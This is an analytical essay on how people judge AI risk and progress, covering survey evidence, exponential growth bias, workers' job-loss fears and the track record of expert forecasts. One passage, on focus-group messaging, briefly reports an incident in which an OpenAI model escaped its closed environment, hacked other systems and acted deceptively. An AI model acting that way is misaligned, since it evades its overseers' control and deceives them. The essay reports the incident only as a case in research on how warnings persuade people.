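| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates probably rose more because the arguments were new to them. Prior familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event, so the more familiar groups did not simply have less room to go up. If newcomers had been guessing at random the first time, some of their estimates would have fallen, but none did. The drop among experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance. People who have already considered an argument shouldn't change their minds much when they hear it again, so it would be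 a mistake to call the familiar groups stubborn.

The audience was very unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. People who choose to attend an evening talk about extinction may also be more open to persuasion than those who don't.

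The event had no control group either, so some of the rise could have come from thinking about the question for an hour, or from a wish to please the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early or ignore the second, the true average change was smaller than the one measured. Nobody checked whether the change lasted until the following week.

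Kestin and Soares also point out that people became more confident in their estimates, and that those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence. They take this as a sign that people really changed their minds. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the new estimates were better, since a persuasive speaker can also make an audience more confident in a bad argument.

The event seems to have changed people's estimates more than Menon and Zhang's passages did. But an hour with a practised speaker is a much stronger treatment than a paragraph in an online survey, so the difference doesn't show that arguments work better than forecasts.

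### A real incident

Engagious, a firm that runs focus groups, tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August.

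In the first round, the script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

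The firm also changed the script between the rounds. It added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The firm was looking for a message that would win support for regulation, and its summary doesn't give the number of participants or the dial scores. Without random assignment, the firm can't separate the effect of the incident from the effects of the script changes or of differences between the people in the two rounds.

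Small groups are still useful for finding out why a message fails. Engagious had expected talk of current problems, such as job losses and harm to children, to make people take catastrophic risks seriously. It had not foreseen that people would need an example of actual harm. A larger experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to hear either the executives' warnings or the incident, with the rest of the script unchanged.

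People can have good reasons to respond more to an incident than to a warning. Listeners have to decide whether to trust a chief executive's warning, but an incident shows that something can happen. It is much weaker evidence of how often similar incidents will happen or how bad they could get. A model that escapes from a test and hacks other systems is a serious matter, but still far from a catastrophe.

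Vivid incidents can also lead people to overrate a threat. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Engagious's participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so part of their horror may have come from films, especially since the script had mentioned Hollywood.

In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies, including a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This fits Menon and Zhang's finding that a forecast could raise concern without raising support for any policy. So evidence that changes how people judge the threat may not change their views on regulation, and vice versa.

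Most participants hadn't heard of the incident until Engagious told them about it, and people seem to miss successful demonstrations of AI too. For *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a University of Utah dissertation, Meikle (2018) asked Americans in September 2017 when computers would be able to do various tasks. An AI had beaten professional poker players earlier that year, but the median answer for when one would do so was 2020. The median answer for beating a human in an image-matching contest was also 2020, although Meikle dates that success to 2015, and 10% thought it would never happen. Some of the other tasks were vague. For example, respondents might reasonably have taken "correctly identify types of cancer" to mean doing so in ordinary hospitals, and given a later date. The poker answer is harder to explain unless people hadn't heard about the win, so some people who appear to discount evidence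 of AI progress may never have seen it.

### Doubling

People who have seen the evidence can still misjudge how fast things will change. Something that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period, but people tend to expect it to grow by the same amount each time. Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias.

The United States had about 25,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases on 22 March 2020 and about 50,000 three days later. Someone who expects another 25,000 every three days will predict 175,000 cases after a further 15 days. But if the number keeps doubling every three days, it will reach 1.6 million in that time, about nine times as many.

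Even people who know about the bias can underestimate exponential growth. The University of Kansas press release on later work by Meikle, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, puts the result of doubling a penny 64 times at more than 184 billion dollars. The correct answer is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times more. In an experiment reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the people estimating case numbers expected others to guess too low, but they still tended to guess too low themselves.

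Correcting the bias may also change what people are willing to do. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period, by 45.7% on average.

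In the second study, half of the participants read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that people often forget this. They became more supportive of social distancing than the control group. In the third study, all participants saw the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number in 15 days. Half of them first had to make four intermediate guesses, at three-day intervals. Their final estimates were 173% higher on average than those of the people who guessed in one step, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from making the intermediate guesses.

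*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) reports a less encouraging replication with German students in November 2020. Half of the students did a similar step-by-step task, and their estimates were 142% higher on average. But the task clearly raised support for only one of four measures, restrictions on personal contact. It made almost no difference to support for closing restaurants or requiring masks, and the small rise for hybrid teaching could have been chance. With only about 60 people per group, the study could have missed modest effects, but one moderately significant result in four tests isn't strong evidence that the task raises support.

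Jäckle and Ettensperger also looked again at the American data and suspected that 10–15% of respondents had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Random answers on a scale with no upper limit push the average up, so the 173% figure may be too high. The effect on estimates appeared in both countries and is probably real, but the effect on support for restrictions is less certain.

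The wording of a growth rate also affects people's estimates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group learned that a disease was growing by 26% a day, and another that it was doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct number of cases was about a million for both groups. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, so doubling times helped a lot, but most people still guessed far too low.

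### Whether AI progress is the same kind of problem

People who extend AI's progress in a straight line will underestimate it in the same way. The nearest thing to a case count for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can reliably complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators*, this length is doubling every five to seven months. If an AI can do one-hour tasks today and two-hour tasks in seven months, a straight line would put it at about six-hour tasks after three years, while continued doubling would put it at about 35 hours, or most of a working week.

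But it is harder to tell how this growth will affect people. Ten times as many infections means roughly ten times as many sick people, but an AI that can do tasks ten times as long won't necessarily put ten times as many people out of work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and gets an AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A nurse or a programmer would find it hard to conclude anything about their own job from that number. The paper also acknowledges that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

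Researchers also disagree about whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then passes an inflection point where growth starts to slow, and they found that this point had already passed. They said they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make their own forecast. The Foundation for American Innovation replied that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released the day the paper came out, were both on the exponential trend. Two models aren't enough to establish the long-run trend, but AI has continued to advance quickly since February, and a plateau looks less likely now than it did then.

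The pandemic also shows how people can go wrong by trusting a doubling time for too long. The United States had fewer than 500,000 confirmed cases on 9 April 2020, not the 1.6 million that continued doubling would have produced, because growth had slowed. Someone who doubts a forecast about AI in 2030 may understand doubling but expect a shortage of money or electricity, for example, to interrupt it.

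Meikle came closest to directly testing whether exponential growth bias makes people underestimate AI. In one study, 455 Americans guessed how much a dollar would grow to at various interest rates. The bias was much worse at high rates. At 10% a year, 61% of people underestimated the amount after 20 years. At 250%, which is close to the growth rate implied by a seven-month doubling time, nearly 99% did.

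If people applied this faulty arithmetic to AI, they should expect it to arrive late. In another study, Meikle asked 388 Americans about AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, or about AI that could pass for human in an hour of typed conversation. The median participant gave the first a 50% chance by 2040, while AI experts surveyed several years earlier had said 2045. For the second, the public said 2030 and the experts 2040. Meikle had predicted that the public would give later dates than the experts, but they gave earlier ones. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys were years apart, but it suggests that people don't base their expectations of AI on a growth rate at all. They may get them from news stories and films, in which case correcting their arithmetic won't change much.

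Meikle also tested whether people accept the consequences of their own assumptions. The study asked 802 people how intelligent computers were compared with humans and how fast computers were improving, then showed them what their answers implied in 50 years. Someone who thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improved by 50% a year, for example, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Agreement with these calculations averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.54 when the question was about chimpanzees instead of humans.

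Meikle attributes the gap to people's wish to stay ahead of machines. That may be part of the reason, but the gap is only a quarter of a point, and both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so people leaned slightly towards accepting the result. Those who rejected it may have meant that computers improve by 50% a year now, not that they will keep doing so for half a century.

*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) later reported two experiments on the same questions. According to the University of Kansas press release, they show that exponential growth bias makes people underestimate AI. Given the dates people chose in the dissertation, that conclusion needs a more direct test. Researchers could adapt the third pandemic study by giving everyone METR's trend, asking half to work through the doublings, and then asking both groups what they expect AI to do to their own jobs. They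 would also need to ask whether people believe the trend will continue, because someone who doesn't believe it has no reason to change their mind after doing the sums.

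## Why workers see more risk for others than for themselves

Most workers expect AI to eliminate jobs, but far fewer expect to lose their own. This self–other gap appears in nearly every survey that measures perceived risk both to others and to oneself. Workers may be discounting evidence that applies to them. But many may know their own jobs well and have correctly concluded that other people's are in more danger.

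### How big the gap is

*Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports one of the widest gaps. They surveyed US heads of household in December 2024 and again a year later. In the later survey, just over 10% of workers worried about losing their own job to AI, up from 5% in the first, but 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 3% and 65%.

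Some of that gap comes from differences between the questions. Workers counted as worried only if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of agreement with "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI." It takes much less to expect layoffs somewhere in an industry. If AI led to 50 layoffs in an industry of a million people, everyone who had predicted layoffs would be right.

For *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank in Washington, asked more than 1,500 American workers about AI's effect on jobs in general and on their own career. Of these workers, 42% called AI a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, and 24% called it a threat to their own career. The gap came mostly from people who expected AI to make little difference to them. For their own career, 38% chose the neutral answer, compared with 24% for jobs in general. The shares who saw an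 opportunity were almost the same, at 31% for their own career and 28% for jobs in general.

Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues (2025), in *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, found that 201 people recruited through social media tended to expect AI to have a bigger impact on other people's jobs than on their own. Only 31.8% expected the impact on their own jobs to be more positive than the impact on other people's. So people seem to think that AI will affect them less than others, but not more positively.

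Other pollsters have found gaps too, including Quinnipiac University, Fox News, and Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, a Pew survey of 11,004 adults:

| Survey | Question about others / about oneself | Others | Oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Fed, December 2025 | Expects layoffs or fewer workers in the industry / worries about own job | 60% | 10% |
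| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Expects fewer job opportunities / is concerned that own job will become obsolete | 70% | 30% |
| EIG | AI is a threat to jobs / to own career | 42% | 24% |
| Rainie and colleagues, December 2022 | AI at work will hurt workers more than it helps / will hurt me more | 32% | 15% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | AI mostly hurts people's daily lives / my own life | 38% | 30% |

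The gap is smaller when the two questions are similar. The Boston Fed and Quinnipiac compared a prediction about the job market with a worry about one's own job, and found gaps of 50 and 40 points. The other three asked nearly the same question about others and about oneself, and found gaps of 8 to 18 points.

The gap between expected harm to workers generally and to oneself remains when people who are unsure are excluded. In the Pew survey, 38% were not sure how AI at work would affect them, and 22% were not sure how it would affect workers generally. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 42% expected more harm than help for workers generally, and about 25% expected it for themselves.

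Americans judge the risk from climate change in much the same way. In long-running surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, roughly six in ten say global warming will harm people in the United States, but fewer than half say it will harm them personally. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people in several countries rated their own chance of infection as lower than an average person's.

Unrealistic optimism is psychologists' term for underestimating one's own risk. Neil Weinstein documented the pattern in 1980 for many kinds of misfortune. But a low estimate can be accurate. A house on high ground is less likely to flood, and someone who worked from home in 2020 was less likely to catch COVID-19 at work than a bus driver.

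### A gap without any mistakes

A hypothetical industry has 100 workers. Ten answer routine customer questions, and each has an 80% chance of losing their job to AI in the next two years. The other 90 repair equipment, and each has a 2% chance. Every worker knows these numbers.

Suppose an industry has 100 workers. Ten work in customer service and each have an 80% chance of losing their job to AI, while the other 90 each have a 2% chance. On average, AI will eliminate 9.8 of these jobs (10 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.02). All 100 workers say yes when a pollster asks whether AI will cause layoffs in the industry, but only the ten in customer service say yes when asked whether they worry about their own job. The answers differ by 90 percentage points even though every worker has judged the risks correctly.

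Asking workers to compare themselves with the average doesn't help either, because when a risk falls heavily on a few people, most people are safer than average. Here the average risk is 9.8%, and 90 of the 100 workers can truthfully say that theirs is lower.

A pollster could detect a bias by asking each worker for two probabilities, one for themselves and one for the average worker. In the example, the workers' estimates of their own risk average 9.8%, the same as the risk they all give for the average worker. If their estimates for themselves averaged 5% instead, they could not all be right. None of the surveys in the table asked for both numbers.

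Even that test would not show which estimate was wrong. People know their own work in detail, but they learn about other people's work largely from the news, where layoffs get more attention than jobs that continue as before. They might judge their own risk well and overestimate everyone else's. EIG points out that people also tend to rate their own situation more positively than the wider economy, so the pattern is not unique to AI.

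But knowing a job well can make someone overlook threats from outside it. An electrician may be right that AI can't rewire a house, but wages could still fall if displaced office workers retrain as electricians. The electrician's employer could also lose business if its customers are out of work.

### Ford's test

George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, agrees that the size of the gap can't prove bias. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, looked instead at whether the gap is different for people who use AI a lot. Ford considered three explanations for the gap, each with its own prediction:

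- **Salience.** News stories make the threat to workers in general easy to picture, while the threat to one's own job stays abstract. Using AI makes it concrete, so heavy users should have a smaller gap.
- **Motivated reasoning.** People look for reasons to believe what they would like to be true. Heavy users have seen AI fail and can tell themselves that it could never do their job, so they should have a larger gap.
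- **Fixed optimism.** Some people always think that bad things happen to others, whatever they learn. Heavy use should make no difference.

Ford used the same December 2022 Pew survey and analysed about 5,100 employed adults. The key quantity is what Ford calls the translation rate. It measures how much more likely workers are to expect a major impact on themselves if they expect one on workers generally. With light users reweighted to resemble heavy users in age, income, industry and other traits, the estimated equation is:

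personal = 0.400 × general + 0.002 × heavy + 0.103 × (general × heavy) + other traits

"Personal" is 1 if the worker expects a major impact on themselves, "general" is 1 if they expect one on workers generally, and "heavy" is 1 if they are a heavy user. Each is 0 otherwise. The translation rate is 0.400 for light users and 0.400 + 0.103, or about 0.50, for heavy users.

The predicted percentages show where these rates come from. Among workers who expected a major impact on workers generally, 49% of light users and 59% of heavy users expected one on themselves. Among workers who did not, the figure was about 9% for both. Subtracting 9 from 49 and from 59 gives the two rates. (Ford's text at one point gives 0.49 and 0.59 as the translation rates, but these are the percentages before subtraction.)

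Heavy users had the smaller gap, so Ford favours the salience explanation. The difference is statistically solid and barely changed when Ford let every other trait affect the translation rate too. But the data have serious problems as a test of how using AI affects people.

Pew ran the survey on 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) gives the wording of the question Ford used to measure AI use: "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" Heavy users were those who answered "several times a day" or "almost constantly". The survey treated spam filters, playlist recommendations and fitness trackers as examples of AI. Almost anyone with an email account interacts with a spam filter every day, so the answers partly measure whether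 people notice AI. Among people who recognised all six of the survey's examples, 44% said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12% of those who recognised two or fewer.

Ford describes the heavy user as someone who has seen AI tools make mistakes, hallucinate and improve rapidly, but few people could have had that experience by mid-December 2022. A safer reading is that workers who knew more about AI were more likely to think it would affect them. This fits Barrera Jimenez and colleagues' finding that the gap was smaller among people who knew more about AI.

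A "major impact" could also be a good one. In the Pew survey, 16% of adults thought AI at work would help them more than it hurt them, and 15% thought the opposite. Some of Ford's heavy users may have expected AI to make their work much better. Ford calls the answers "concern", but respondents were not asked about harm.

Another possibility is that heavy users had jobs that AI was more likely to change. Ford replies that such exposure should raise personal concern among all heavy users, including those who expected no major impact on workers generally. This reply isn't very convincing, because a programmer who thinks AI will hardly matter to anyone will not expect it to matter to programmers, however exposed the job is. Ford concedes that the data cannot separate the effect of salience from that of job exposure, and that people may use AI more because they already connect it with their work.

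The result also doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. If salience raised the translation rate by 0.15 and motivated reasoning lowered it by 0.05, Ford would still have found an increase of 0.10. Experiments on professional identity test motivated reasoning more directly.

Ford predicts that the gap will close as more people use AI. Quinnipiac's polls give mixed support. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people concerned about their own job rose from 21% to 30%. The gap between these last two shares widened from 35 to 40 percentage points, but the smaller share also rose from 38% to 43% of the larger one.

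### A one-in-five chance

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. It was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't.

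The typical worker puts the chance lower than one in five, though. Among people who didn't use AI at work, 53% put it below 5%, compared with 40% of people who used it. A minority with high answers pulls the average up, including the 10% of users who put the chance above 50%. An average of 20% can therefore fit with the Boston Fed's finding that only one worker in ten is worried. The average for all workers also depends heavily on the March 2026 wave, the only one in which the researchers asked people who didn't use AI at work.

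Some answers are probably too high. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% over the next year, which works out to about 24% over two years. A 20% chance of losing it to AI alone would make up most of that. Fears may have risen sharply since 2024, but people can also give a higher number when a question names a frightening cause than when it asks about job loss in general.

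Hartley and colleagues then looked for past job losses. They compared occupations where language models could speed up many tasks with those where the models could speed up few, before and after ChatGPT's release. For each ten-point increase in the share of an occupation's workers expected to use AI, job postings were 2.7% lower, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month was 0.14 percentage points higher. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

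They conclude that the fears "are not borne out", which is fair for the period they studied. But a worker who answered in March 2026 was predicting what would happen by March 2028. The job-posting data end in February 2025 and the layoff data end in late 2025, so they can't refute that prediction. AI has also become much more capable since then.

The estimates are also compatible with a sizeable rise in the monthly unemployment risk, of up to 0.37 percentage points from about 1.1%. Over two years, a rise of 0.37 points would increase a worker's chance of becoming unemployed from about 23% to about 30%.

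One alternative measure, Anthropic's score of how exposed each occupation is, did show a significant effect, with postings 11% lower for each ten-point increase in expected use. The researchers distrust this result because the score relies largely on how people actually use AI. Companies that were already cutting back may have pushed their staff to use AI more, which would make AI use high where jobs were disappearing anyway. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

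Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that close to 3% of workers have lost a job to AI. It cites a poll of 1,250 employed adults, in which 6% had moved into a role that AI created and 9% had received a promotion linked to AI between 2023 and 2026. A poll of employed people misses anyone who lost a job and hasn't found another, so the true share is probably higher.

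This evidence suggests that 20% is too high a forecast for the whole workforce, since AI would have to displace people much faster than it did up to 2025. It is weaker evidence about the most worried workers, who may know that their employer is planning cuts or that AI already does most of what their team used to do. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether these workers are foreseeing job losses or misreading their own experience. It would help to follow the same people until 2028 and check whether those who gave a 50% chance lost their jobs more often than colleagues in the same occupation who gave 5%.

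### What using AI does to fear

Hartley and colleagues found that, among people who used AI at work, each extra ten hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of their own chance of losing their job to AI. This held within broad occupational groups and after adjusting for age, education, gender and race. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, so a similar person who spent 25 hours would give an estimate about six points higher.

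The researchers think people learn what AI can do by using it, and the tasks they use it for give some support to this. Of the users who were less afraid than the median, 48.5% used AI for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful group. The more fearful group used it more for programming and technology design. Someone who drafts emails with AI may feel it speeds them up, while a programmer who watches it write working code sees it do the main part of the job.

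But fear could also lead workers to use AI. In protection motivation theory, learning to use AI is a coping response, and workers who feel threatened have more reason to learn. An employer who plans to automate a department may also tell its staff to use AI more, which would raise both their hours of AI use and their real risk.

EIG found the opposite pattern. Workers who did not use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to their own career, and 31 points more likely to call it a threat to jobs in general. EIG suggests that using AI reassures people by showing them its limitations, but it is just as plausible that people who dislike AI avoid it. Hartley and colleagues looked at use at work, whereas EIG also counted personal use, such as planning and entertainment, which gives people little idea of whether AI could do their job.

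The Boston Fed results could reconcile the two. Its economists asked workers with some exposure to AI whether they agreed that it made them feel more productive. An estimated 6.4% of those who strongly disagreed worried about losing their job to AI, compared with 21.2% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed and 6.1% of those who strongly agreed. The middle group had handed some tasks to AI without gaining much from it, and they were the most likely to report new and unmanageable demands at work.

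On this account, using AI reassures people when they feel they have mastered it, which is close to what Rogers called self-efficacy. However, only 6% of the workers in this analysis strongly agreed that AI made them more productive. The survey covers roughly 1,300 household heads, so that group contains at most about 80 people. Their confidence could also be misplaced, because an employer whose staff become much more productive may decide it needs fewer of them.

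Experience can also change how capable people think AI is. The academic publisher Wiley surveyed nearly 5,000 researchers about 43 possible uses of AI for a report described in *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025), and ran another survey later in 2025. Between the two surveys, the share of researchers using AI tools rose from 57% to 84%, according to Business Wire's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*. In the earlier survey, researchers thought AI already outperformed people in more than half of the possible uses, but in the later one, they thought so for less than a third.

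Wiley attributes the drop to first-hand experience. That may be right, but the two surveys used different samples. Briefly's *AI gets more 'meh' the more you use it, researchers find* reports that the later survey had 2,430 participants and that early adopters still thought AI was ahead of humans in 59% of uses. If experience lowered people's opinion of AI, early adopters should have been among the least impressed. But they may have been enthusiasts from the start, which would hide any disappointment.

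Wiley's results are compatible with the finding that heavier users are more afraid for their jobs, because Wiley asked how good AI is, while Hartley and colleagues asked about losing a job. A researcher can think AI is worse than a human at most tasks and still fear that an employer will choose it because it is cheaper.

Judgements based on hands-on use also go out of date. Someone who tried AI in 2025 and was disappointed had good evidence about that year's models, but their experience is a weak reason to dismiss a report about a model released in late 2026. To test how using AI affects workers' views of the risk, researchers could give a random half of a group of workers a current AI tool for their main tasks, and ask everyone before and after how likely they and their colleagues are to lose their jobs.

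## How experts and forecasters judge AI progress

People who build AI, or forecast it for a living, have far more to go on than someone who tried a chatbot in 2025 and gave up on it, but whether they judge AI better depends on what they are judging. People can mostly observe what AI can do now, but they have to forecast how fast it will improve, and someone who uses AI all day can still get that wrong. The harm that follows will depend on companies, governments and the economy as well as on the technology, so a machine-learning researcher may know no more about it than a historian does.

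### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how Anthropic's staff and the American public answered mostly the same questions, which Anthropic asked in August 2026. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, describes the method. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, and 1,334 staff answered an internal poll. Both groups saw eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They were asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether anyone would actually use AI that way.

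Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, but disagreed about what it would be able to do by 2030. 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the public.

The 39% slightly overstates the share of adults who expected such a discovery, because the researchers left out "don't know" answers, which made up 12–21% of responses depending on the question. If the Nobel question was typical, only 31–34% of all adults said they expected one. But the figure rose to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September. Neither difference changes the 52-point gap much.

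Anthropic's staff may expect more because of what they see at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that individual employees produced more as they took up new AI tools. Few members of the public have seen anything like that. But Anthropic has rebuilt its work around AI, so its staff may also overestimate how easily a hospital or a building firm could do the same.

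Selection could produce the same gap, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic. Money could matter too, since staff who hold shares gain if investors come to share their optimism. To separate experience from selection, the company could ask new employees the Nobel question on their first day and again a year later. If their answers barely changed, experience would not be the main cause.

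Insiders can also be wrong about the present. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. These are self-reports, and METR (2026) gives a reason to distrust high ones. In its survey, people estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had sped them up. So experts who know how people misjudge their own productivity seem to give lower estimates.

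Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model, which implied US growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the median member of the public and 17.1% for the median AI company employee. Respondents did not predict these numbers themselves. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked for growth forecasts directly, and the median answer was 2.5% a year in every group: the public, academic economists, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and AI company employees. The samples differ, but it seems unlikely that most AI company employees expect growth of 17%. They may believe that AI saves a great deal of time but that something else will hold the economy back.

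In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Most of the disagreement between the groups therefore seems to be about how capable AI will become. A good way to judge that is to check how earlier forecasts turned out.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd concluded that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world politics, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The article includes these forecasts:

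| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will solve a famous unsolved maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
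| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The maths solution that OpenAI published in September was to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but anyone who thinks this solution is of Nobel standard would say that the staff in Anthropic's survey were proved right within weeks.

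The table can't be used to rank the groups, because they answered different questions. Todd's verdict on company leaders is also less precise than the others. It is a rule of thumb that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. That is up to three times as long as they predicted, a large error in proportion, but a delay of a year is much smaller than the AI researchers' error of nearly three decades.

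The choice of forecasts matters too. Most come from an article Todd wrote in March 2025 or from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey Todd joined in August of that year. Todd did not write the panel's questions, which makes bias less likely, but the forecasts in the article are mostly about test scores and revenue, where growth has been fastest. Critics had also accused the article of believing company hype, so Todd had some interest in finding that the hype was justified. However, Todd openly admits to poor forecasts, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

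Many of the misses also share a cause, so they are closer to one mistake than to several. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often predicted progress midway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd, who follows AI for a living, also made an arithmetical mistake, a version of the exponential growth bias that the public showed in the pandemic. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, steady progress should take it from 10% to 20% in another, not from 10% to 12%.

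Still, the basic finding doesn't depend on Todd's selection. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. It repeats this finding in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The record of famous predictions suggests the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By 15 August it had settled five, and four of those had failed because they expected progress too soon, including the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. Both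 tallies can be right, because bold predictions attract attention, so a list of well-known ones includes more overconfident forecasters than a panel does.

Labeling a forecast "missed" also doesn't show how far off it was. The ledger lists the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a failure. Claude passed that level in Anthropic's own code the following year, but Anthropic is an unusual company, and the software industry as a whole may still be far from it.

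*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, its creators graded their early predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, and in July they revised this to about 75%. At that speed, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Revenue, however, grew faster than predicted. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

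People have not underestimated everything about AI. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. A person who ignored forecasts of mass unemployment by 2026 has a better record on employment than on benchmarks.

### When experts expect AGI

The same panel gives much later dates for a broader milestone, the arrival of AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, based on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

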